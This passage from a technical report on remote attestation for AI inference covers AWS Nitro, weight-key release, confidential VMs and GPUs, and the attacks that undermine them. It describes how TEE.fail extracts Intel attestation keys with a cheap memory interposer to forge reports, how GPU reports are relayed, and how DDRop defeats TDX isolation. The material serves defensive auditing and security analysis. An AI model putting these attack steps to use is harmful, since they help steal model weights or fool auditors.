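PCR0 and PCR1 would normally cover the code that Amazon itself puts into the virtual machine. AWS keeps their values constant so that it can update this code safely. This is reasonable, because a change could lock out customers who had sealed a disk key to those values.

But the firmware measures the boot program, so altered firmware could record the reviewed program's hash in PCR4, start a different program, and leave no trace in PCR0. Even an auditor who had read the firmware's source could not tell from the attestation document whether the server was running that version.

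A real firmware measurement in PCR0 would help even without the source code. Auditors and customers could compare values and investigate if one customer's server differed from thousands of others. Because PCR0 is a constant, firmware made for one target looks the same as everyone else's. A dishonest hypervisor could fake a real measurement too, so the constant hides tampering that a real measurement would reveal only when someone has altered the firmware but not the hypervisor. Amazon could probably reduce this problem by signing the real measurement in a separate field that no customer's key depends on.

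### Releasing the key to the weights only to reviewed software

In the checks described so far, the auditor asks for evidence and then decides what to do about a mismatch. Attestation can also control access to the model weights. The owner stores the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine with the right measurements. Sealing a key to a TPM does something similar for one machine, but a key service can run elsewhere and supply keys to any number of machines.

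Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by a security company and the AI company that makes Claude, gives a reference design:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays inside the key service. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The server boots and creates a temporary pair of keys. It requests an attestation document that includes the public half.
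3. The server sends the document and the encrypted data key to the key service.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with its policy.
5. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again to the public key in the document, and sends it back.
6. The server recovers the data key with the private half and decrypts the weights.

The temporary key protects against someone copying the attestation document and presenting it from another machine, because only the original server can read the reply. Users' own software can use the same method to encrypt a prompt so that only a server with the right measurements can open it.

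Amazon's key service can do this checking itself. The owner writes the reference measurements into the key's policy, and the service rejects any request without a matching attestation document.

The policy is the weak point. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic put it, access to the weights now depends on having permission from the key service rather than knowing the key, and whoever can edit the policy can grant that permission. In their example, an attacker gets around the attestation without defeating it by taking over the owner's AWS administrator account, finding the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, and adding a line to the policy.

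Old entries in a policy are dangerous too. If the owner deploys an image that fixes a vulnerability in the inference code but leaves the old image's measurement on the approved list, an attacker with access to the owner's account can start the old image, exploit the vulnerability and collect the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". An enclave is an isolated environment like the one that receives the key.

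Who can exploit these weaknesses depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

| Where the key service runs | Who could get the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's key service, in the owner's cloud account | Anyone who can edit the policy, and the provider | Little extra work, since it may already support attestation |
| A machine that the owner controls | The owner, or an intruder on that machine | The owner must build the service securely, protect its connection and check attestation correctly |
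| Inside the isolated environment that runs the model | Nobody outside, unless the code or the isolation fails | The key needs somewhere safe to survive a restart |

The provider's key service is the most convenient option, but on Amazon's cloud Amazon then signs the evidence, checks it and holds the key. If the owner runs the service on their own machine, the provider no longer checks the evidence or holds the key, but the owner becomes responsible for code that is easy to get wrong, as the flaw in Google's go-attestation library showed. If the key service runs inside the isolated environment, the key never leaves it. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the two strictest effectively require this arrangement. It is awkward because some of these environments have no permanent storage. One workaround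 is to keep a copy running at all times and hold the key in its encrypted memory.

That comparison concerns how to protect the owner from everybody else, whereas the auditor wants protection from the owner. An owner who runs the key service can approve any software at any time, and can change the policy after the auditor has inspected it. The version inside the isolated environment helps the auditor because the rule for releasing the key can be part of the measured code. The auditor can then read the rule, and changing it changes the measurement. Otherwise the auditor would need a veto over policy changes, or at least a record of them that the owner can't edit. Even then, an owner who has kept another copy of the weights can run them elsewhere.

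### Reviews, proofs and contracts

All of this depends on the Nitro Hypervisor. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), in which the security firm Trail of Bits examined Amazon's isolated environments, treats the hypervisor as trusted and adds that "we must assume it behaves correctly and not maliciously".

Nitro combines hardware and software. Separate cards handle networking and storage, a security chip protects the server's firmware, and a deliberately small hypervisor divides up the processor and memory. Amazon says its staff cannot log in to these servers or read customers' memory. It also says that even its most privileged operators can do maintenance only through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

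Amazon hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review seven claims of this kind. In the German edition of the report, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, Redford and Kuan (2023) found that Nitro's design fully supported all seven. In Amazon's account of the review, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori quotes the verdict that, as a matter of design, NCC "found no gaps".

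The reviewers assessed only the design, by interviewing Amazon's engineers and reading documents that Amazon supplied. They didn't test anything or examine in detail how Amazon had built any component. They did not assess the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, the firmware and software on those cards, the general control plane, or the physical security of the buildings, and they gave no assurance that the system matches its design. The review is decent evidence that Amazon meant to shut its own staff out and thought hard about how. It came more than two years before EC2 instance attestation, and none of the seven claims concerns whether the hypervisor signs true measurements.

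One claim is that Nitro servers run only tested and signed software, deployed by an authorised system, and that no employee can put code on them directly. Redford and Kuan judged that this process gives a rogue employee no opportunity to do so. But the process does not prevent the company itself from deciding to change what the servers run, because the company controls the signing and deployment and can make the change by following its own rules.

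The Nitro Isolation Engine is more impressive evidence on a narrower point. It is a small program that runs beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the tables that set which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' memory only through it. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reports that the Amazon team wrote it in a restricted form of the Rust programming language and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) gives a figure of 330,000.

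The team proved that the code meets its specification and runs without crashes or memory errors. They also proved that nobody outside a virtual machine can learn its private data, except what the machine is allowed to disclose, and that operations on one virtual machine do not affect another's private data. The work resembles the seL4 developers' proofs, but it covers part of a hypervisor in commercial use.

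The engine became generally available in June 2026, on instances with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. A server with GPUs usually has an Intel or AMD processor, so the auditor's server probably doesn't have the engine. Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs cover the operations for starting, running and stopping a virtual machine, and that they assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source and the proofs.

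A proof also applies only to the code the team analysed, so the auditor's original problem recurs at the hypervisor layer. Because the attestation document has no field for a hypervisor measurement, a customer can't verify that a given server runs the proved version.

AWS has written the limits on its operators' access into its service terms, so customers would have a legal claim if they discovered a breach. The auditor and the model's users normally have no such contract with Amazon. In slides that make Amazon's case for Nitro, Wilson concedes that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

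### The hypervisor flaws of 2026

An honest provider can still run a faulty hypervisor. Many clouds use KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and in 2026 researchers disclosed at least three serious flaws in it.

The Januscape flaw became public on July 6. It had been in Linux for 16 years, and Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The published exploit crashes the host from inside a virtual machine. A researcher, Kim, also has an unreleased exploit that runs code on the host. Security Affairs' *Januscape* quotes Kim naming Google's and Amazon's clouds as examples of the kind of cloud at risk. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* says the fix must go into the hypervisor's kernel, so customers have to wait for their provider to install it.

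PwnEscape followed in October. Wallen explains in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* that a few malformed network packets from a virtual machine could corrupt data on the host. The finder received $50,000, and the vulnerability got a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

In November Oren Yomtov of Terra Security showed what such a flaw can expose. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers rented a virtual machine from the provider DigitalOcean and read about 127 GB of the host's memory from inside it. On a shared server, that memory can include data from other customers' machines.

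KVM confines each virtual machine with a table that translates the machine's memory addresses into physical ones. Some hosts let a virtual machine run another one inside itself. When a reset signal stopped the inner machine on an AMD processor, KVM failed to switch back to the outer machine's table, and the processor kept using a page of memory that the kernel had already freed. The attacker waited for the kernel to reuse that page, filled it with forged table entries, and could then reach any part of the host's memory. On their own server, the researchers also changed 32 bytes of the running host kernel.

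The error came from a 2022 patch for another security flaw. It affected only AMD hosts that allowed virtual machines to run inside other virtual machines, and many of the cloud providers the researchers surveyed had that feature disabled. DigitalOcean patched its servers. Nobody has reported an attack outside research, but no guidance exists for detecting past attacks.

Attestation doesn't detect an escape like this, because the escape leaves the victim's boot record unchanged. The victim's server booted the reviewed software, so its PCRs are right and its documents pass every check even while an attacker copies the prompts out of memory. An attacker who can write to the host could also change the running program. Where the vTPM is an ordinary program on the host, its private keys are in the same host memory.

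None of these reports shows an attack on Nitro. The November flaw is a good argument for the Nitro Isolation Engine, which controls the same kind of table and has proofs about how it handles that table. The lack of recently discovered holes in an ordinary hypervisor is a much weaker reason to rely on it, since Januscape went unnoticed for 16 years in code that anyone could read.

### What a dishonest, hacked or compelled provider could still do

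Attestation rooted in the provider leaves the provider, or anyone with equivalent control of its systems, able to do the following:

- Sign an attestation document with the reviewed measurements for a server that is running something else.
- Start the virtual machine with altered firmware, which on Amazon's cloud would not show in PCR0 or PCR1.
- Install a hypervisor that reads or changes customers' memory, without changing any customer's PCRs.
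- Copy a vTPM's keys and registers to another machine, which could then answer in the original's place.
- Decrypt the weights with its own key service, whatever the policy says.
- Do any of this to one customer only, so that everyone else's checks keep passing.

The only safeguards against a dishonest provider are internal controls that the provider wrote itself. An intruder who has broken into a single host might read the memory of the virtual machines on it, but would need the signing keys or control of the system that deploys new hypervisors to forge evidence for other hosts.

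NCC's review helps least with legal compulsion. A government could order a provider to act against one customer and keep the order secret. If the government asks for existing access, the provider has a good answer if it can say that it has no mechanism for that. But in some countries the government might order it to build one, and a service contract wouldn't override that order.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models and run them on their own clouds. An auditor who checks one of those services with a vTPM relies on a signature from the company under audit.

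## Attestation rooted in the chip maker: confidential virtual machines and GPUs

With a virtual TPM, the cloud provider signs the evidence about its own servers. With a confidential virtual machine, the processor signs the evidence instead, using a key that the chip's maker certifies. The processor also encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the hypervisor can start and stop the machine but can't read the prompts and weights inside it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code in this way and can attest to what it runs.

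The large clouds use two designs: AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions).

### How the processor shuts out the hypervisor

Under SEV-SNP or TDX, the hypervisor still decides which memory each virtual machine gets, but the processor encrypts whatever the machine writes there. The processor creates a separate key for each machine when it starts and destroys the key when the machine stops, and no software can read the key, as Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026).

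Encrypting memory doesn't by itself prevent tampering. *coco with amd sev* (2025) describes a replay attack, in which the hypervisor saves a page of encrypted memory and puts it back later. The hypervisor can't read the page, but restoring it might, for example, undo a change that removed an administrator's access. Earlier versions of AMD's SEV encrypted memory without preventing replay attacks, and SEV-SNP added that protection.

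The isolation covers only the processor and the guest's private memory. Disks and network cards are outside it, so the guest has to encrypt whatever it sends to them.

### What the launch measurement covers

The hypervisor supplies the first code that the guest runs. On an AMD chip, a separate security processor hashes this code while loading it into encrypted memory, and the result is the launch measurement. If the hypervisor supplies different code, the measurement will change.

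The measurement usually covers only the guest firmware, the first code to run in the virtual machine. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what the large clouds offer, notes that this measurement omits the operating system and its files. An auditor who checked it would know which firmware started, but not which inference program or model the machine then loaded.

On AMD chips, a method called measured direct boot closes this gap. The firmware contains an empty table, which the hypervisor fills with hashes of the kernel, its start-up files and its start-up options. The security processor includes this table in the launch measurement, and the firmware then checks each item against its hash in the table. If the hypervisor enters the hash of a different kernel, the launch measurement changes. If it enters the right hash but supplies a different kernel, the firmware's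 check fails. The start-up options can include the top hash of a read-only disk image, so one launch measurement can cover all the software on the image.

Intel's design has one register for the launch measurement and four more that work like a TPM's PCRs. The guest firmware and the later boot stages extend those four with hashes of the configuration, the kernel and the start-up options. The evidence so covers the operating system, but only if the firmware measured it correctly.

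The launch measurement doesn't cover everything the hypervisor gives the guest. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, it leaves out the contents of the table that lists the processor's features. The security processor instead checks this table against its own rules, which helps only if the guest's kernel uses the checked table at every stage of the boot.

### Reading an AMD report

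Software in the guest can ask the security processor for a signed report at any time. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2023) defines the format. These fields matter most to the auditor:

| Field | Contents | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Hash of what the hypervisor loaded at launch | The reference value, ideally computed from source |
| Report data | 64 bytes chosen by software in the guest | The auditor's nonce and the server's public key |
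| TCB version | Versions of the chip's own firmware and microcode | Nothing older than the last serious fix |
| Guest policy | Rules that the chip enforces for this virtual machine | Debugging switched off |
| Host data | A value that the host attached at launch | On some services, the hash of a configuration file |
| Chip or provider identifier | Which chip, or which cloud provider, the signing key belongs to | The expected kind of key |
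| Signature | Made with a key that AMD certifies | A chain of certificates ending at AMD's root |

The nonce shows that the report is fresh, as it does in a TPM quote. The public key belongs to a temporary pair that the reviewed software creates. The key lets the auditor or a user send messages that only this server can read, as with Amazon's attestation documents. When the nonce and the key don't both fit in 64 bytes, the software can use a hash of the two instead.

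The security processor signs these 64 bytes without interpreting them, so they are only as reliable as the software that supplied them. An intruder who controls the guest can request a genuine report containing the intruder's own public key. The auditor therefore has to check the measurement before relying on the key.

The version field helps auditors guard against old, vulnerable firmware by letting them set a minimum version and reject anything below it. AMD derives the signing key partly from the firmware versions, so a chip running faulty firmware can't pass it off as a newer version. The guest policy contains a different minimum. *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), an IETF draft standard for describing these reports, lists it as the minimum version of the interface between the guest and AMD's firmware.

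If the policy allows debugging, the host can inspect the guest's memory despite the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a key service gives the key for the weights to a machine in debug mode, an attacker can probably also decrypt the weights outside the TEE. The report is otherwise genuine, so a verifier that ignores this setting accepts an unprotected machine. The Phala server that attackers breached in 2026 was also in a developer mode, though not necessarily this one.

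Intel's evidence has similar contents but is signed differently. The processor produces a report that only that processor can check. A small isolated program from Intel checks the report and signs it with an attestation key. A second key certifies the attestation key, and Intel issues the certificate for that second key.

AMD chips can sign attestation reports with either of two keys. One comes from secrets in the individual chip, so its signature identifies the chip. The other comes from a seed that AMD keeps for a particular cloud provider, and its signature identifies only the provider. The provider's key makes it easier to move customers between servers, but the auditor can't tell whether two reports signed with it came from the same chip. A thief who extracted that key from one server could presumably also imitate other servers in that cloud.

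### What AWS, Azure and Google Cloud still control

Eisoldt and colleagues compared the three largest clouds in March 2025. Suzaki (2026), in *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing*, a talk at the FOSDEM conference in February, reported on running attestation software on all three. The clouds use the same processors but differ in almost everything around them:

| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
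|---|---|---|---|
| Designs available (2026) | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP and TDX | SEV-SNP and TDX |
| Key that signs AMD reports (2026) | The provider's | The chip's | The chip's |
| Where the guest gets its report (2026) | Processor | Virtual TPM | Processor |
| Guest firmware (2025) | Open source | Closed | Closed |
| What measures the operating system (2025) | Only a virtual TPM outside the guest | A virtual TPM inside the guest, in closed software | With TDX, closed firmware; with SEV-SNP, only the provider's virtual TPM |

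AWS publishes its guest firmware, so an auditor can rebuild it and compute the expected launch measurement. That measurement covers only the firmware, so to learn which operating system started, the auditor needs NitroTPM and has to trust the hypervisor again. If the hypervisor provides false information, the processor could be encrypting the memory of the wrong software.

Azure runs its own layer, called a paravisor, beneath the customer's operating system. The paravisor runs inside the encrypted memory at a higher privilege level than the operating system, and it contains the virtual TPM. It requests the AMD report once, during start-up, and stores it. The auditor therefore can't include a nonce in the AMD report, but can include one in a quote from the virtual TPM. The stored report contains a hash that covers the virtual TPM's key, which links the quote to the report. The auditor can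 then use the AMD-signed report to check the paravisor and the quote to check the operating system.

The paravisor on Azure was closed source in 2025, so customers could see its hash but couldn't match it to any source code. Microsoft was developing an open-source version, OpenHCL, but did not yet use it for these machines. Azure's AMD reports gave the highest privilege level, which puzzled Suzaki because a Microsoft article puts the customer's operating system two levels lower. The paravisor probably requested the report. With TDX on Azure, Suzaki found all four of Intel's extra registers filled with zeros, so an auditor there too depends on the virtual TPM to check the operating system.

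Azure's confidential containers come closer to what the auditor wants. The customer writes a policy that lists the permitted container images by hash, and the AMD report includes a hash of the policy. But the program that enforces the policy was closed source too.

Google lets the guest request reports directly and include the auditor's nonce in them. In Suzaki's tests with TDX, the registers identified the operating system. Eisoldt and colleagues found measurements that could uniquely identify a customer's machine only in Google's TDX offering. The weak point is the firmware that fills in the registers, because it is closed source and the auditor can compare its hash only with a value that Google publishes.

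Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that the provider remains a trusted party in all of these offerings, contrary to how providers market them. That is correct for a customer who mainly worries about the provider. They also note that some customers mostly want protection from other customers. The auditor is in a similar position, since it mainly worries about the model owner.

The processor measures even closed firmware, so customers can compare their hashes with each other's. Amazon's PCR0 doesn't allow this comparison because it is constant. A provider could still give every customer the same backdoor, or publish the hash of a special version as if it were legitimate.

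The provider also controls whether the machine runs. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that the operator can cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the virtual machine. This doesn't expose the weights, but it means an auditor can't treat missing evidence as proof of cheating.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

The processor's protection does not cover the GPU. Weights and prompts reach it over PCIe, a connection the host can monitor, and the GPU needs them unencrypted in its own memory to compute with them. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This mode works only with a confidential virtual machine.

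NVIDIA has published little about how the mode works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting traffic between the GPU and its driver, the software through which a computer operates it. On an H100, the start-up goes roughly like this:

1. The GPU starts its firmware in stages and checks NVIDIA's signature on each one.
2. The driver, inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU. Both sides derive a set of encryption keys from it.
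3. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its control registers.
4. Software in the virtual machine requests an attestation report from the GPU and checks it.
5. If the check succeeds, the virtual machine allows work to start on the GPU.

From then on, the processor and the GPU exchange data through a shared area of ordinary memory. The sender encrypts the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts it in its own protected memory.

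The researchers tested the block in step 3 by reading the GPU's entire register space, about 4.2 million locations, from the host. With the confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't documented what these registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why the registers need to stay visible. They also found that some bookkeeping data crosses the shared memory unencrypted. They could not determine how NVIDIA protects the path that carries most of the computation, because that software is closed source.

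### GPU attestation, and tying it to the processor's report

Each GPU has a unique key, fixed in the chip during manufacture. The GPU combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, which it uses to sign its report. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root, using its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also uses an NVIDIA service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

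The GPU's attestation report contains up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with reference values downloaded from NVIDIA. Since the firmware is closed, the auditor can't compute the reference values from source. A successful check shows that the GPU is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA approves, but it doesn't show which model is on the GPU. That evidence has to come from the CPU side, where the inference program loads the weights.

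The auditor therefore needs to know that both reports describe the same server. Sending one nonce to both devices is not enough, because a server could forward the nonce to a GPU somewhere else. The software inside the virtual machine can check the GPU better, since it holds one end of the encrypted connection to it. The auditor can rely on this check after reading its code and confirming from the processor's report that the server runs that code, because a model owner who removed the check would change the measurement.

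This works only if the measurement covers the code that checks the GPU. If a service's launch measurement covers only the firmware, the owner could remove that code without changing the processor's report.

### Native support and bridging

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include a GPU or other AI chip in a confidential system. One is native support, where the AI chip has its own TEE, which decrypts data, isolates it and attests to its own state. In the stricter form of this design, only the AI chip can obtain the keys. The processor passes along encrypted data that it can't read, so its software isn't in the part of the TCB that protects secrets. In the other form, the processor also has a TEE, and an encrypted channel connects the two. NVIDIA's confidential mode works this way, so the processor's software can access unencrypted prompts and weights, and the auditor has to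 review that software.

Bridging is used for AI chips without such features. The processor or hypervisor ensures that only the protected program can reach the AI chip, for example by reserving the connection for certain processor cores. Alternatively, the designer treats the whole virtual machine as the protected environment, with the AI chip attached to it. Amazon's attested GPU instances appear to use this second approach.

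Bridging allows a wider choice of chips, but data crosses to the AI chip unencrypted, so someone who can tap the connection can read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the approach is "not airtight". The AI chip's debugging tools and performance counters can also give an attacker access, so the system has to switch them off. Treating the whole virtual machine as protected also adds its entire operating system to the TCB.

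### Models that need several GPUs

Google Cloud's confidential machine type for the H100 has one GPU with 80 GB of memory. About 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each would fill it, leaving no room for users' prompts, and the largest models need many times more memory.

On Hopper servers, one confidential virtual machine can now use several GPUs, but only in a mode that leaves the direct links between them unencrypted. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA chose this for speed. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts these links. Models that span several servers also need protected connections between the servers, which Trask and colleagues list as future work.

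Engineers are also trying to remove the shared memory area. With a technique called Trusted I/O, a GPU that has passed its checks could read the virtual machine's private memory directly, and hardware would encrypt the connection. The first parts reached Linux in February 2026. Until the rest arrives, software has to encrypt each transfer, which slows transfers and means a mistake can leave data unprotected.

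### What the protection costs

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to nearly 40%. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented an H100 from Google Cloud and ran two models with and without protection. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs.

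| GPUs | Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | First word 21.8% later, throughput 15.0% lower |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | First word 27.8% later, throughput 17.5% lower |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | Throughput 34–39% lower |
| One B200, adjusted software | Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% in the worst |
| Four B200s, adjusted software | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% |
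| Eight B200s, adjusted software | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3%, but around 14% for short answers |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report larger throughput gaps (17.7% and 21.1%) because they divide the difference by the confidential result, while the percentages in the table are relative to the ordinary result.

Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication. The GPU computes about as fast as usual, but each instruction from the processor takes roughly 12 microseconds longer to submit. In one test, producing the next piece of text for a batch of eight requests took about 185 instructions, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it with a single instruction. In the 34–39% cases, the GPU also sat idle while the processor collected each result, and a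 software patch fixed that. Encrypting the links between GPUs reduces their bandwidth by 10–18%. No patch can remove this loss, but dividing the model differently can reduce the traffic.

The H100 figures may therefore reflect the software as much as the chip. Wang and colleagues did not profile where the time went. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of under 5% for the H100. Careful tuning can probably achieve that, but a customer should not expect it from a default installation. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low numbers, although they published the bad results along with the good ones. They didn't measure start-up or attestation time. Loading the weights also takes longer, since transfers from processor to GPU are about 15 times slower.

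The slowdown from confidential mode matters to the auditor because it gives the model owner a reason to turn the mode off. An owner will probably accept a 2% loss of throughput but may not accept losing a third. NVIDIA's profiling tools also stop working properly in confidential mode, which could tempt engineers to disable it while they look for a fault.

### Who is left to trust

Suppose the auditor's server runs as a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU, and the measurement covers the whole software image. The hypervisor, the host firmware, the control plane and the provider's administrators can no longer read the weights or change the program unnoticed, provided that the hardware works. These parties remain:

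| Party | What the auditor still trusts it for |
|---|---|
| AMD or Intel | The processor, its closed firmware, and the keys and certificates behind its reports |
| NVIDIA | The GPU, its closed firmware, the reference values and the revocation service |
| Cloud provider | Any closed guest firmware or paravisor, the physical security of the building, and keeping the machine running |
| Authors of the guest software | Code without exploitable flaws, since a measurement only identifies it |
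| Whoever builds the software | A faithful build, unless the auditor can reproduce it |
| Whoever checks the reports | Correct checking, unless the auditor does it |

NVIDIA gives a similar list of things that confidential computing doesn't prevent, including a malicious image from the model's owner, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs prompts, side channels (leaks through timing and other indirect signs) and physical attacks.

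### Would the provider and the chip maker have to collude?

Trask and colleagues make the stronger claim that a cloud provider and a hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break a TEE's guarantees. The provider has the server but can't produce the chip's signature, while the manufacturer could certify a false key but has no access to the server or the customer's data. A customer who thinks the two are unlikely to conspire can therefore have "very high confidence" in the result.

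This is a good argument under certain conditions, most of which the paper discusses:

- The secrets in the chips, and the manufacturer's certification keys, stay secret.
- The hardware has no flaw that lets the provider in without the manufacturer's help.
- The auditor can rebuild all the software above the chip's own firmware and get the same measurements.
- That software neither leaks data nor lets an administrator log in and change it.
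- The auditor checks the reports independently and supplies the nonce.
- The provider and the manufacturer are separate companies.

The chip's firmware is an exception to the rebuilding requirement, because AMD and Intel keep parts of it closed. Trask and colleagues argue that the auditor already trusts the manufacturer for the signature, and that every user of the chip gets the same firmware, so a provider can't use it to target one customer. This argument doesn't apply to the provider's own closed software. On the Azure and Google services that Eisoldt and colleagues examined, the provider could have put a backdoor in its firmware or paravisor without a chip maker's help.

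The paper's pilot did not meet all the conditions either. It tested a Google model on Google's cloud with an outside evaluator's secret prompts, and many of the paper's authors work at Google. The paper acknowledges that outsiders could not reproduce the individual operating system builds, that some of Google's inference code remained closed, and that Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google could therefore, in principle, have cheated without anyone else's help. The evaluator knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement.

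Adding a GPU makes collusion slightly easier, because the GPU also handles the weights and prompts unencrypted. A dishonest provider would need help from either the processor's maker or NVIDIA. With Amazon's Nitro system, the provider would need no outside help, because Amazon also makes the hardware that protects the customer. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so the US government could try to compel a provider and a chip maker to cooperate.

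## How attestation has been forged, relayed and undermined

A processor's attestation report is good evidence only if nobody has tampered with the server's memory, the processor sets up its protections correctly even when the host is hostile, and the report comes from the machine at the other end of the auditor's connection. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published attacks on all three assumptions.

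### What memory encryption leaves out

The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it over the memory bus, the wires that lead to the memory modules. On current Intel and AMD servers, this encryption has two weaknesses.

The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the bus can't read the data directly but can see when a value recurs. If they can work out what some of the values are, they can build a dictionary and look up the rest.

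The encryption also lacks a freshness check, so the processor can't detect when it reads back an old version of the data. SEV-SNP defends against replay attacks by stopping the host's software from writing to a guest's memory, but this doesn't stop someone who tampers with the memory modules themselves. Wilke's dissertation at the University of Lübeck describes getting around such restrictions with brief physical access to the modules, and then forging SEV-SNP reports.

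Intel and AMD accepted these weaknesses in order to protect more memory. A freshness check requires the processor to keep a version number for every piece of memory and consult it on every read, and this overhead grows with the amount of memory. Intel's older TEE for single programs, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), had stronger encryption on PCs. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel weakened the encryption on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes, so the older design would be of little use for an AI service.

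### TEE.fail

WireTap and Battering RAM, both from autumn 2025, were the first attacks to exploit these weaknesses on Intel servers with a cheap interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. According to Intel (2025), WireTap built a dictionary of encrypted values, while Battering RAM redirected memory addresses to read and change protected data. Both worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

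TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and works on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

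The researchers mainly targeted the Intel-certified key used to authenticate a server's attestation key. An isolated Intel program holds this key in encrypted memory. When signing, the program repeatedly looks up table entries determined by the key. Because the encryption is deterministic, the researchers could recognise each entry from its encrypted form and work out the key by observing a single signing operation.

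Whoever has this key can sign a report containing any measurement, on any computer, even one without a protected environment. The machines the researchers took keys from had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a check for old firmware would not have flagged them. A dishonest model owner could buy one suitable server, extract its key in private, and use it to sign false reports for ordinary rented servers running a cheaper model, without anyone touching the rented servers the auditor asks about.

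The researchers also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation without stealing any NVIDIA keys. They took a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. Software inside the confidential virtual machine should catch this, but only the processor's report shows that it is running. By forging that report, the researchers passed NVIDIA's check while running their work on an unprotected GPU. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running containers under TDX.

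In another test, the researchers took a private key directly from the protected memory of Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share. Better protection of Intel's keys would not have prevented this. An AI service that keeps the key to its weights or its users' prompts in protected memory could presumably have it stolen in the same way.

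AMD's newest server chips have an optional feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a guest's memory but doesn't hide traffic on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on one of these chips. The keys belonged to the guest's software, not AMD's attestation system, so the attack exposes a customer's secrets but doesn't forge an attestation report.

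### DDRop

TEE.fail reads traffic on the memory bus, while DDRop interferes with it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that drops selected writes to memory. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, and the processor treats it as current. The researchers, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, disclosed the attack in September 2026.

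The parts for this DDR5 interposer cost $159, and the attacker needs only one short visit to install it. The rest of the attack happens in software, provided the attacker also controls the hypervisor and the host firmware. The interposer runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice than earlier DDR5 interposers that had to slow the memory down.

DDRop affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with the most serious results on TDX. Intel's trusted firmware keeps a table that determines which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. When the firmware tries to clear a new part of the table, DDRop drops the write, so entries the attacker prepared earlier remain. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach memory that should be off limits.

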